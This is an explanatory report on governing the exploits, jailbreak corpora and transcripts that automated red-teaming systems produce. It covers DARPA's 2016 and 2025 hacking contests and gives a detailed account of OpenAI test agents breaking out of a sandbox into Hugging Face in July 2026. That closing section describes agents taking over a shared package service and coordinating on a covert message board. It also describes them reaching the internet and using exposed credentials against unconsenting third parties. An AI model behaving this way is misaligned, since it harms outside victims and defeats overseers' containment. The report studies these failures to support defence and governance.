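# Containing and governing the attack tools that automated red teaming systems produce

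## What automated red teaming systems produce and how it can cause harm

An automated red teaming system is software that looks for weaknesses in a target and tests them by attacking it. The name comes from red teaming, in which an organisation has a friendly group play the enemy to learn where its defences fail. The target may be a program, a company's network or an AI model, and the attacker is now usually an AI agent. Organisations use these systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a range of models to attack a staging copy of its own research platform for two weeks. The models found real faults, including a misconfiguration that let an attacker impersonate other users, and the institute's staff fixed it.

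A successful run also gives the owner a working attack, and anyone else who obtains it can use it just as effectively until someone fixes the flaw. Safeguards have to address both this risk and the risk that the system attacks an unintended target.

### How a run works

Testers normally put the target, or a copy of it, in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated network where people can practise or measure attacks. The simplest kind of test is the capture-the-flag exercise, whose goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag.

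The agent placed in this environment is an AI model connected to tools and left to pursue a task over many steps. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how a program wrapped around the model sends it the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool, the wrapper runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model has what it needs. Tools range from a calendar lookup to permission to run any command on the user's computer. Red teaming requires tools with broad access, which is one reason containment is hard.

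The agent then searches for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Older automated tools called fuzzers feed a program malformed input and wait for it to crash. Language models can also read the code and notice that the programmer trusted something they shouldn't have. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that conventional scanners tend to miss this kind of error. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times without catching the problem.

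After finding a candidate vulnerability, the agent tries to write an exploit, which is code or a sequence of actions that uses the vulnerability. The attack's success then has to be confirmed by evidence other than the model's own account. In a capture-the-flag exercise, capturing the flag is enough. For less clear-cut settings, the consultancy Booz Allen, which has a commercial interest in such testing, scores models on network traffic, host logs and other records from the live environment rather than the model's claims.

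Maintainers want working exploits because false alarms waste their time. A suspected flaw may be harmless, because no outsider can reach the faulty code or because a later check catches the error, and a maintainer who receives hundreds of reports must work through them one at a time. A working exploit shows that the flaw is real. It may be the only convincing evidence of a logic error, which can let the wrong person in without crashing the program. But such a proof is also very nearly a weapon. A careful tester can write one that does no damage once inside a system, but it still solves the difficult part of an attack, which is getting in. Attackers also want to confirm that their exploits work. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and validate exploits for them, and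 judged that the resulting arsenal would be impractical to manage without AI.

### The outputs

What comes out of a run varies in how much work it leaves to a stranger who gets hold of it.

A vulnerability report leaves an attacker the most work, because it describes the flaw and where it is, but the attacker still has to build the attack. The report is most sensitive when the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it (the term also covers an exploit for one). An input that triggers a crash is one step closer to a working attack. Often the crash is only a symptom that an engineer must investigate, but sometimes it is itself the harm. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

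A working exploit leaves an attacker little to do, and it has a market price. Companies called exploit brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Exploits can also be combined. Mythos Preview linked several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, into a chain that took an attacker from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported this after the maintainers had patched the vulnerabilities. Chains complicate any rule that grades vulnerabilities individually, because one that looks minor alone may be essential to the attack.

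Captured credentials (passwords, access keys, and hashes, the scrambled forms of passwords that computers store) are useful against only one organisation, but a software update does not cancel them. Someone has to know that they have been captured and change them. A test can also leave access behind in the target, so containing a test includes cleaning up after it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* records one model using progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved it time and money.

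When the target is an AI model, the output is an attack prompt, usually a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI has used intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, and trained its models against them. It also keeps the jailbreaks it finds, and before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 it re-ran some from earlier testing periods to make sure that old vulnerabilities had not returned. Such a store is an attack corpus, a term that covers any collection of exploits, attack prompts, test solutions or records of attacks. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in twelve still got through, and the jailbreaks that worked would be the most useful part of the corpus to a thief.

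The last output is the transcript, a full record of a run that includes every command, every reply from the target, the failed attempts and the one that worked. It can contain all the other outputs, including credentials. Researchers want transcripts because outsiders can't verify a result without them, but an attacker could use the same transcripts as instructions.

### Four routes to harm

The system may act outside its test. An agent told to break into one machine can reach others if its sandbox leaks or if the testers have given it outbound access (the ability to reach other networks, including the internet). Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI models under test breached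 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In most cases the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

The output of these systems may leak, and a store of working attacks is worth stealing. The best documented thefts, of exploits from the US National Security Agency and of testing tools from the security company FireEye, predate AI agents. Computers that run AI systems have since become targets too. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who compromised AI software and the components it depends on, then tried to move from there into the wider network.

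The output or the tool may go to too many people, and this route has the most evidence of present harm. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the rise to attackers adopting agent frameworks originally designed for red teaming and running them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

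According to the NCSC, attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. But the tools made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, though the agency doubts that this will last.

Attackers can also find new uses for old collections of vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experiment with a public knowledge base distilled from more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform had gathered between 2010 and 2016. The people who filed those reports could hardly have foreseen this use, and no one can recall material that is already public. AISI makes this point about open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, noting that users can remove the safeguards after release and run copies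 on private machines where no one monitors them.

Finally, an authorised user may misuse the system. Developers now give some of their most capable hacking models only to vetted users, usually under conditions and monitoring, which is known as restricted access. Vetting reduces the number of users but does not guarantee that they are honest or that their passwords are safe. There is little public evidence about this kind of misuse. Anthropic sets out which organisations and security professionals may use its models with fewer blocks, and reports no case of an approved user carrying out an attack with them. The vetting may be working, or misuse by insiders may go unnoticed because it looks much like ordinary work.

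### What the systems could do by the end of 2026

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. The work took five months, with the security firm SpecterOps helping to build the range and the NCSC helping to review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weak path for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network without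 human help in every run they completed, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

In AISI's hardened cyber range, AI models started on a machine connected to the network, with no credentials for the company's systems. Their only instruction was to capture the administrator's password hash in the research network. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

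AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports several test conditions that made the task easier than a real intrusion. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which in a deployed model include classifiers that detect and block dangerous hacking requests or actions. Testers often do this to measure a model's full capabilities. The test range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. One Windows defence for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

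That last error matters most for interpreting the success rate, which is good evidence about attacks inside the network but much weaker evidence about breaching its perimeter. The absence of defenders also matters because current attack frameworks are so noisy. Still, the older model failed every time with safeguards also off, so an easy range cannot fully explain the results. Zorz also reports AISI's view that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could each have improved the results.

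A second measurement, using 226 challenges built on real systems, supports this finding. The testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI on the challenges, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most remained unsolved, so success in one simulated network does not carry over to every real product.

Criminals had reached a less advanced stage some months earlier. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. Several criminal groups had planned a mass attack together. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that a login may require, on a popular open-source system administration tool, but it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password.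 Google informed the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that a patch followed and that mistakes in the criminals' implementation had probably hindered them anyway.

Google is confident that AI was involved largely because the code has textbook formatting, many explanatory comments, and a made-up severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, although the flaw was a mistaken assumption of the sort that language models are good at spotting. Google did not believe that its own model, Gemini, was used, and did not name another. No public evidence ties the script to a red teaming product, so the case shows that criminals can obtain this kind of output but not where they get it.

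### Questions to ask of each case

The first thing to establish about any incident or policy is who could access the tool and its output. This may be a few named employees, vetted customers, or anyone with an internet connection.

Containment depends on the sandbox, the limits on outbound access and the credentials within the agent's reach. Specialists spent five months on the Zero Energy simulation, yet a router error still gave the models an unintended path. That path led further into the simulation, but a similar mistake at the outer edge of a test could let the models out.

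The harm a run can cause depends partly on who is watching and whether they can stop it while it is under way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted longer than a working day, so a reviewer who reads the transcript the next morning may learn of an escape hours after it happened.

People who find flaws in other people's software usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and publish details only after a fix or a deadline. An agent that strays into a stranger's network creates a different duty, which is to tell a victim who may not know that any test was taking place.

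Clients hire penetration testers to break into their systems under rules of engagement, a written agreement on which systems the testers may attack, how, when, and when to stop. The owner of a system outside that agreement has not consented to being attacked. If an agent attacks such a system, responsibility for the damage could fall on the company that built the model, the one that ran the test, or the one that configured the network. In 2026 these were often three different organisations.

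## DARPA's contests for automated hacking machines, 2016 and 2025

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two contests for machines that find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016, before language models could do such work, and the AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025. DARPA supplied the targets both times, so consent was not in doubt. It still had to deal with the attacks that the machines would write, and it did so differently in each contest.

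### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, according to DARPA's programme summary, *CGC*. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by the people who designed the scoring, describes a qualifying round in which the machines had 24 hours to work through 131 unfamiliar programs. Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. It lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, based on the start and end times in Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

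Each machine had to keep a set of small services running on one networked computer. All seven received the same services as compiled programs, without the source code, and every service contained at least one vulnerability. A machine could replace its own copy of a service with a patched version and attack its rivals' copies. An attack counted if it crashed the service in a controlled way, with values the contest software had set beforehand, or if it read four bytes from a designated area of memory. Price and colleagues describe these as stand-ins for taking over a machine and stealing a secret.

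For each service in each round, a team's score was:

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the service failed its functional tests or if a patch noticeably slowed it or increased its memory use. Security was 2 if no rival had broken the service in that round and 1 if any had. Evaluation was 1 + x/6, where x was how many of the six rivals the team's own attack worked against. A team with full availability, an unbroken service and an attack that worked on three rivals earned 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 points, out of a possible 4.

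Because the terms multiply, a team could not win by attacking while its own services failed. The reward for patching was weaker than it looks, because a service went offline for a round while its patch went in and scored zero for that round. Suppose a team has no attack of its own and its patch works perfectly. If rivals are breaking the service, the team loses 1 point during the offline round and gains 1 point in every later round of attack, so it soon recovers the lost point. If nobody is breaking the service, the team loses 2 points and gains nothing. Competitors proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable during the final, and Price and colleagues concluded that waiting for an attack before patching would have scored better.

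The qualifying round had encouraged defence more than the final did, because the organisers ran their own attacks against every replacement program and a machine that only attacked scored zero. Price and colleagues suggest that doing the same in the final might have given teams more reason to patch.

Mayhem, a system built by ForAllSecure of Pittsburgh, won the $2 million first prize. Communications of the ACM puts its score at 270,042, about 3% ahead of the runner-up, Xandra. Mayhem then entered the contest for human teams at DEF CON, the hacking conference in the same city, and finished last of 15. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, had expected this, saying that any other finish "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

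### Containment by an incompatible target

DARPA put two barriers around the contest, a physical air gap and an operating system that nobody else used.

Under DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016), officials had to remove every wireless device from the enclosure and disconnect every cable that crossed its boundary. After that, no digital media could go in, and only referees and officials appointed by DARPA could enter, following a security sweep. Data could leave only by one-way transfer. Teams lost remote access to their machines on the afternoon before the final, as DARPA had warned them in *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016), and could not repair anything once play began. The U.S. Department of War describes 15 supercomputers watched by eight referees.

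Under the event plan, the contest software paused play automatically when log files went missing, when it could not reach a computer, or when a computer's software configuration changed. If anyone identified an attack on the contest itself, play had to stop until the programme manager had approved the investigation's findings and the remedy.

DARPA said the air gap was there to enforce the ban on human help. Containing the attacks was a side benefit.

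The operating system, DECREE, did more to make the attacks harmless. Programs ask an operating system for services through system calls. Linux has several hundred of these, and DECREE had seven. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) lists them: a program could stop, obtain memory, release memory, wait, get random data, receive data and send data. None of these calls opens a file, starts another program or makes a new network connection, so an attacker who took complete control of a DECREE service could have done little with it. The services also communicated in protocols invented for the contest, so an exploit for one of them had no targets outside it. At the launch, DARPA (2014) called DECREE "incompatible with any other software in the world" and presented it as a safe environment for experiments.

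Safety was only one motive for the unfamiliar design. The FAQ says it was meant to ensure that machines worked everything out for themselves, and Intel's *Simics Software Automates Cyber Grand Challenge Validation* adds that a simpler system made the problem small enough to attempt.

The incompatibility had limits, and DARPA did not rely on it alone. DECREE was a layer on top of an ordinary open-source operating system, running on ordinary Intel processors. DARPA reserved the right to patch the underlying system up to and during the final, in case a machine found a way to attack it. *cb multios* describes how developers have since adapted the contest's programs to run on Linux and Apple's OS X by rebuilding the missing calls. This does little harm because the vulnerable programs have no real users, which was a more lasting protection than the unusual operating system.

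Exploits written for DECREE were useless on other systems, but the ability to find the planted flaws was useful there too. The flaws were of types that MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, catalogues from real software.

Few owners of attack corpora can safely publish them, but the exploits in this contest were harmless, so DARPA was able to release all the code that the machines produced in the final. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* still offers the challenges, submissions and scores to anyone.

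Some systems also did more than the scoring required. One team's attacks went into an endless loop after scoring, which tied up the rival's processor and slowed its other services. Several teams hid back doors in their patched programs in case a rival copied them, though no rival did. These tactics were gamesmanship inside the enclosure, but on a real network the first would have disrupted services that nobody had agreed to test, and the second would have put a new vulnerability into something labelled as a fix. Anyone who accepts patches from such a system therefore has to check them as carefully as the exploits.

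### What the containment cost

Price and colleagues concede that the services were much smaller than most real ones. Some used so little memory that a patch needing slightly more could reduce the availability score to zero. The organisers tried to fix this by padding each program with an unused PDF file and a pointless calculation on it. Teams found that they could delete the padding and use the freed resources for generic defences, which hid flaws without correcting them. The organisers' measurements therefore failed to ensure the targeted repairs they had wanted.

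The planted flaws were also all errors in handling memory. A contest built this way can't test whether an attacker would use a stolen password or notice a badly configured router, and both matter in the tests and incidents of 2026. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won DARPA's second contest, describes the first as a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture". That description is fair, although according to Intel's account, DECREE could run software well beyond toy examples.

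### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest competition so far for building fully autonomous systems of this kind. Contestants worked on copies of widely used open-source projects, written in C or Java, in which the organisers had planted new vulnerabilities. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, lists the Linux kernel and the web server nginx as examples of these projects.

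To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, but did not have to use the flaw to take control of anything. The organisers ran the input in a test harness fitted with sanitizers, which detect unsafe behaviour such as a program writing outside its own memory. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reports that the scoring rewarded finding flaws, proving them and patching them correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper by contestants, reports that the organisers also checked the patches by hand after the contest.

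The 2025 contest replaced the 2016 air gap with limited internet access. *ATLANTIS* describes rounds with internet access only to approved commercial AI models and the resources teams needed to build their systems. According to the paper, this isolation kept the competition fair. Team Atlanta, a group from three universities and Samsung Research, won $4 million. After the semifinal, DARPA (2024) announced that to compete in the final and accept prizes, teams had to agree to release their systems.

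According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists found 54 of the 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA's results page lists 86% found and 68% patched. The figures agree if the higher percentages are out of 63 planted vulnerabilities, since 54 is 86% of 63 and 43 is 68%. The results page describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but 43 out of 54 would be 80%.

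DARPA's cost figure of about $152 per task also needs care, because a successful task could be a single proof, a single patch or a report on a suspected flaw. In the final round, the finalists spent $359,000 on computing and AI models and found 54 planted flaws between them, or about $6,600 per flaw. That figure is higher partly because seven teams were often doing the same work. Neither figure includes the time engineers spent building the systems. Even so, $6,600 is low compared with the cost of many weeks of an expert's labour.

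The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from the US health research agency that supported the contest, reports six in C projects and 12 in Java projects. The organisers handled them through coordinated disclosure, and the maintainers of one C project had found and patched theirs in parallel. CyberScoop notes that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Three of those 11 patches came without a triggering input, so a system can sometimes repair a flaw without first producing an attack, though maintainers would then have less evidence that the flaw was real.

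### Changing the target or limiting the proof

The 2016 contest could require more dangerous skills because its targets were invented for the contest. The machines had to control a crash precisely or extract a secret, which is close to a full exploit. The 2025 contest used real software and required only an input that made a program misbehave in a detectable way. An attacker would usually need to do more work to turn such an input into an exploit.

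The planted flaws in the second contest offered further protection because they existed only in DARPA's copies of the software. An input that triggered one could not harm anyone running the published version. For the 18 real flaws, the organisers instead depended on prompt repair and on keeping the details private until the flaws were fixed.

In 2016 DARPA published attacks that did not work on any software in use, but in 2025 the finalists published their systems, which anyone can run on real open-source code. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, can use these systems without paying for a commercial product, and so can attackers. The risk seems smaller than with the red teaming frameworks that criminals adopted in the autumn of 2026, because the contest rewarded repairs and required only an input that triggers a flaw, not a full attack. However, the contest's rules do not bind people who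 download the systems, and they can add the missing steps.

### Whether either design could serve today

An evaluator in late 2026 usually wants to know what a model could do to a real company or product. A DECREE-style test would measure only whether the model can reason about an unfamiliar program. The result would be little help in predicting how the model would do in a company network like AISI's Zero Energy.

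An incompatible target would also be a weaker safeguard than it was in 2016, when the machines were specialised programs built for one contest. An AI agent with general tools can already operate ordinary computers, so it could still attack other systems within reach. Evaluators need the air gap to prevent that, and it has become harder to arrange. The strongest models run on their developers' servers, so an outside tester must either keep a connection open, as DARPA did in 2025, or persuade the developer to run the model inside the enclosure. Open-weight models avoid this difficulty. Some evaluators object to full isolation anyway, arguing that a test without internet access understates what a model can do.

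The 2025 design is now more useful than the 2016 one for measuring how well models find and repair flaws. Organisers can plant new vulnerabilities in current software, so they know the right answers in advance, and they can test each patch. But two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to turn a crash into an intrusion, and a developer most needs to know about that ability before deciding how widely to release a model. Stronger models would probably also find more flaws that the organisers did not plant, and maintainers would have to deal with the reports.

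A test could combine the two designs by planting flaws in real software, asking for complete exploits and keeping everything behind an air gap. Exploits for the planted flaws would fail against the published software, but any techniques they used to get past its standard defences might still work. A capable model might also break in through a flaw that was already in the software.

The pause rules from 2016 would be easier to reuse because they need no special operating system. They would need some adjustment, since an agent attacking a simulated company will knock computers offline as part of the exercise. The alarms would have to monitor the equipment around the test, where the test plan includes no legitimate reason for a missing log or a changed setting.

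## The OpenAI models that broke out of a test and into Hugging Face

Alarms around OpenAI's testing equipment went off twice in the two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, in July 2026. Staff let the test continue after the first alarm. After the second, they took a compromised service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later. The agents were working on a hacking test when they got into Hugging Face's production systems, from 11 to 13 July. Nobody at OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own models until 20 July.

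OpenAI published the fullest account, a technical report, on 26 August. Hugging Face had published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

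### The isolation OpenAI intended

The test, ExploitGym, is a public collection of hacking tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and on a research model of similar scale that it never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model.

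Each run had its own container, a closed software environment with a command line and other tools. OpenAI controlled the network from outside the container, and in this test the containers had no direct internet connection. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach one internal service, its own copy of JFrog's package manager Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet for them. Tens of thousands of agents took the test in parallel. OpenAI intended each to work alone, but they all used the same package service, and until early July many research runs logged in to it with the same credentials.

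OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, as testers often do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's coding agents to stay within bounds, and without the second model that checks their riskier actions. OpenAI used monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It did not run them on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the report. Safety therefore depended almost entirely on containment, which included a service that could reach both the agents and the internet.

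### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began in training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but it left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note in the service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. They did not need to exploit a vulnerability to build it, because the shared credentials already allowed them to write files.

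On 26 May agents reached the internet through the package service, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. Other agents, which were allowed web access for an unrelated task, used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident led to the July attack, but it also involved Hugging Face and happened more than six weeks earlier.

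A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the scanning to the test and recognised that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

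The agents kept control of the service for another week and used it so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had stopped giving new runs the shared credentials, blocked the flaw, reported it to JFrog and started a clean copy of the service, which erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

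These repairs closed the route the agents had used to become administrators. But the package service was still between the agents and the internet, and they still had good reason to probe it.

### Six days in July

The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI's table of events puts the first successful visit to an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, roughly three hours later.

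Agents started a new message board that day. OpenAI had erased the old messages, but it had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the old board. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea of a new board more obvious. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents were posting there. About 1,200 eventually took part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

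On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine that hosted its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent reached the internet through the package service instead. The same day, agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer was using the application to run CyberGym, a related hacking test, and the agents made it a base for later work.

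On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server expose credentials for the company's production systems, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on such servers. They then went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents joined the attack.

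At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and by early that day all 11 that the reviewers had identified as the main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The attack had already weakened considerably by then, and no one has attributed that to a safeguard.

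### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort real security signals from routine noise. Its staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The attacking agents had run with the equivalent filters, called cyber classifiers, turned off. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users.

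Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the intervening five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI treats this incident as separate from the Hugging Face attack, but while investigating it on 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored at an outside service. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the truth emerged when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done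 so. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate for the 19 July activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found, contained and disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its models were involved.

### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle uploaded datasets, and gained full control of at least one production machine. They took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private test data and put some of it in public repositories on the site. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but nobody merged the change.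 Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean.

The agents could have done more damage than they did. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and moved with some caution. According to a passage quoted by the forum user skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the post-mortem covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's own systems.

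Published counts of the other victims differ because they measure different things. On 28 July OpenAI counted four accounts on four other services. Agents had used one to relay outgoing traffic and one for storage, and had only read from the other two. The August report describes two outside parties besides Hugging Face: the Modal customer and a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the same two.

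These are most likely the relay and the storage account, because the August report covers accounts that helped the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had said in July that the two read-only accounts did not. The match is imperfect because the July count covered accounts that agents had entered with exposed credentials, and the Modal customer's application did not require a login. If so, the incident involved Hugging Face and four other services, two of which were used in the attack. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised. Agents also used ordinary public tools such as paste sites, which OpenAI does not count because no account or platform was breached.

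### The layers that failed

The package service undermined the isolation by giving separate runs a common place to write and an indirect path out. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep different users' activity apart. Stronger containers would not have solved either problem as long as they all depended on the same service.

Shared credentials mattered most in May and June, when they let agents write to the service and gave them a starting point for becoming administrators. Staff removed these credentials from new runs before testing resumed, but the agents still escaped in July, so the shared credentials cannot explain that escape. The agents got into Hugging Face with credentials that its own users had exposed publicly.

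The outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly on 9 July, but they did not stop the package service from making requests on an agent's behalf. OpenAI now accepts that blocking direct access is not enough if a run can reach another system that has its own access.

OpenAI's handling of alerts failed in a different way each time. In May a team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board or its significance. In June the responders understood the activity and let it continue. In July they found a serious compromise but treated it as a software fault and repaired it, without considering what tens of thousands more agents would do with the repaired version. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

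The last failure was in cleanup. On 13 July, agents gained administrator rights over the rebuilt package service, and nobody noticed. On 19 July, in a separate run, agents of a different research model from the same family as the forthcoming Astra found key material and code left over from that break-in. The leftovers were in a part of the service that anyone on the network could read, and the agents used them to gain administrator rights as well. RAND had recorded a model building on another model's leftover progress inside a test, but here the leftovers gave access to OpenAI's real systems.

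Deleting a run's container would not have removed this material. Staff have to clean up every shared place where a run can write and replace any credentials the run could have read. Both depend on someone noticing the break-in first.

### Why the agents kept going

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of them (22%). Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

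That is strong evidence that hopeless tasks led agents to join the board, but having a hopeless task was not enough on its own. If OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents evenly over the tasks, at least 4,000 of them had a task that had never been solved, yet only about 1,200 agents joined the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer it let them reason, and it had given some of them far more reasoning time than any customer can buy.

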